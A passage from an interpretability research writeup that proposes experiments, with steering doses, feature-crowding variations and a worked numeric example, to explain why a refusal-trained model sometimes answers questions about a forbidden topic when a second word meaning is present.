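If the link is intact and nothing else contributes, $\alpha^{*}$ equals the shortfall $\theta - s$. On a plot of dose against reading, the questions lie on a straight line that falls to zero at the threshold. A broken link puts them above that line. In the earlier example of a link at 70% strength, the model needs a dose of 0.24 even though its reading is already high enough. Under an early check, the dose should match the shortfall at the check, and a dose added after the check should do nothing. If the researcher uses the plain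 reading, overlap and a weak meaning give the same line, so this experiment cannot tell them apart.

Several studies have done part of this. Adding a harm direction restored most of the missing refusals in Sarvam-30B, but nobody matched the dose to each request's shortfall. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) comes closer. It tested 13 requests in two conversational settings. The same change to the activations restored refusal for 11 requests in one setting and none in the other, where the refusal reading started lower. An extra push along the refusal direction raised the second setting's count to 11 as well, while a random push of the same size raised it only to one. These results fit a threshold, but because the push was along the refusal direction, they don't show whether the harm signal was weak.

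Strengthening only one reading is difficult. When Karne pushed a safety classifier's activations toward blunt wording, removing the push's harm component left roughly half of the effect. The fishing experiment needs the same controls: a push without the fishing component and a random push of equal size. The researcher should also remove any part of the fishing direction that lies along the refusal direction, or the push may trigger refusal directly.

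Large doses push activations to places they never reach on their own. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* originally tested Gemma 2 2B with pushes 6 to 25 times as large as the activations themselves. A rerun at 0.31 times their size turned 30% of wrong answers into refusals, against 3 to 7% for random directions. At 0.92 times, it turned 40% into refusals, but random directions turned up to 20%. The smaller dose therefore gave better evidence, despite its weaker effect. Doses in the fishing experiment should stay within the range of readings that plain fishing questions produce.

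Steering may have no effect on some questions. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) found that about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at ordinary strength, and that steering them harder often made the text incoherent. Dropping such prompts, or counting gibberish as refusal, would make the relationship between steering strength and refusal look more consistent than it is.

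### Changing the number of features per dimension

To vary the crowding in a model, which the other experiments leave unchanged, researchers have to train their own small transformers on an invented language with a known number of topics. Each text mixes a few topics and ends in a question, and the model learns to refuse questions about one particular topic. With 64 dimensions and 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 topics, the ratio of features to dimensions runs from 0.5 to 8. More topics also make the task harder, so a second series should keep 256 topics and reduce the width from 512 to 32 dimensions. If an effect follows the ratio in both series, difficulty alone is unlikely to explain it.

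The measurement is the range of strengths at which a model answers about the refused topic. Take the earlier example, in which the strengths of the two meanings add up to one and the threshold is $\theta$. The range starts at a strength of 0.5 and ends at

$$b_{\max} = \frac{\theta-c}{1-c}$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the two topics' directions. For a threshold of 0.8, the range ends at 0.80 without overlap, at 0.84 with a cosine of −0.25 and at 0.73 with a cosine of +0.25. Positive overlap narrows the range more than negative overlap widens it. If crowding produces both signs equally often, the average range gets slightly narrower as the model gets more crowded, which is the opposite of what one might expect from the overlap view.

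The better prediction is therefore that, within one model, pairs of topics with more negative cosines should have wider ranges. Crowded models should have more such pairs. The steps in strength have to be about 0.01, because steps of 0.1 would miss such small differences. If the range depends only on the threshold, the timing of the check or the link to refusal, it should not vary with the cosine.

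A crowded network may stop storing some topics, as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did, and it would then fail to refuse because it has stored nothing about the topic. The experiment should therefore include only topics that the model answered questions about correctly before refusal training. Training may also protect the refused topic from interference because it penalizes errors on that topic heavily, as it did for important features in the toy networks of Ahnouch and Elaachak. The researcher should therefore measure the cosines rather than rely on the ratio of features to dimensions. If models of different widths differ in how readily they refuse overall, $d'$ and $c$ can separate that from a difference in how well they tell the topics apart.

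### When the model did not understand the question

All five experiments count refusals, but a model can also refuse because it doesn't understand the request. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, show that such refusals can badly distort a result. They gave four models 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests on matching themes, both in plain text and in an altered written form. Their main measure is the harm gap, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones.

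| Model | Harmful refused, altered form | Harmless refused, altered form | Harm gap, plain text | Harm gap, altered form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 99% | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 30% | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 93% | 48% | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 91% | 63% | 0.37 | 0.28 |

Llama's refusals no longer depended on whether the request was harmful, even though the harmful requests alone make it look the safest of the four models. Most of this change came from the instructions that went with the altered text, since Llama's harm gap had already dropped to 0.16 when Zhang and colleagues put unaltered requests inside the same instructions. The ten sentences added in the graded fishing series could have a similar effect, which is why the series between two permitted meanings matters.

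The team also asked each model to restate the requests. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and written form, comprehension of harmful and harmless requests differed by at most two percentage points, so the gaps in the table do not come from a difference in understanding. In another written form, Mistral refused every request, harmful or not. This would have looked like perfect safety if the comprehension check had not shown that Mistral could not restate any of them.

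The same study also included an internal measurement, which the team later withdrew. The researchers fitted a harm direction on the plain requests and applied it to the altered versions, where it separated harmful from harmless almost perfectly in all four models. This seemed to show that the models still represented the harm but failed to use it. However, the altered versions were made from the same requests used in the fit, so the separation could have come from features of individual requests. When the team held requests out of the fit, the score fell to between 0.62 and 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. That is lower than probes scored on unseen plain text in the same models. It is still unknown whether the altered form weakens the harm signal or leaves it intact but unused.

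The fishing experiments could easily repeat this mistake, because they compare many versions of the same question. All eleven versions of a question have to go in the same set, either the one used to fit the direction or the one used to test it. Harmful and harmless requests also need to be matched for length. In the study, the harmful requests averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, and length alone ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 65% of the time. Repeating runs also helps, since 1 to 4% of refusal verdicts changed between runs with identical settings.

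The wording of a refusal can also help tell the explanations apart. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* found separate directions for refusing out of ignorance and refusing for safety. Adding either direction made models refuse more, but the reason they gave depended on which one was added. A fishing model that says it doesn't know the answer is not refusing in the way it was trained to, so the researcher should count that reply separately.

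### The predictions side by side

| Experiment | State | Weak meaning | Early check | Broken link | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the second meaning in steps | Partly done | Unrefused answers have low readings at every layer | Low reading at the check, high later | High reading at the check | Low plain reading, high corrected one |
| Remove the leftover harmless meaning | Partly done | No refusal | No refusal | No refusal, unless that meaning opposes refusal directly | Refusal returns as the plain reading rises |
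| Move the late meaning to an earlier layer | Proposal for refusal | No refusal | Refusal returns, if the move ends at or below the check | No refusal | Usually no refusal |
| Strengthen the topic reading | Partly done | Dose equals the shortfall | The same, but only at or below the check | Dose exceeds the shortfall | Dose equals the plain shortfall |
| Change features per dimension | Proposal | No effect of overlap | No effect of overlap | No effect of overlap | Wider range for pairs with negative overlap |

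Suppose a team runs all five experiments on a fishing model with 32 layers. Using plain questions, the team finds a refusal threshold of 0.8 at layer 14, and the curve has a steepness of 20, as in the earlier example. The team then takes questions about a bass that the model answered with fishing advice. For simplicity, assume they all have the same readings. The plain fishing reading is 0.55 at layer 14 and 0.56 at layer 20. A corrected reader that ignores music gives 0.85. Music has a strength of 1 and a cosine of −0.3 with fishing.

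An early check would require the reading at layer 20 to rise above 0.8, and it does not, which counts against that explanation. Moving the late vector down to layer 10 confirms this, because the model then refuses 1% of the questions, no more than with the control vector.

The doses are evidence against a broken link. Half of the questions get a refusal after a dose of 0.25, exactly the shortfall in the plain reading, so refusal responds normally to that reading. A team that had only the corrected reading would probably report a broken link, because the model answered even though 0.85 is above the threshold.

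The same dose also fits a weak meaning perfectly, but subtracting the music feature's contribution rules that explanation out. If the meaning were merely weak, the subtraction would leave the reading at 0.55, and the model would refuse about 1% of the questions. Instead, the reading rises to 0.85 and the model refuses 73% of them. If the team had ablated the whole music direction, the reading would have risen only to 0.85 × 0.91, or 0.77, and the model would have refused only 37% of the questions. With a slightly higher threshold, this cruder method could have hidden the effect.

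This still does not prove superposition. A question about music usually isn't about fishing, so the model may have learned to count musical context as evidence against the forbidden topic. The team can test this in the small transformers by making two of their topics rarely occur together, then training models of different widths on identical data. If the cosine between those topics is −0.30 with 64 dimensions and −0.06 with 256, for example, the overlap comes mostly from a shortage of dimensions. If it stays at −0.30 however wide the model is, the shortage is not the cause, and the model has probably learned to treat one topic as evidence against the other.
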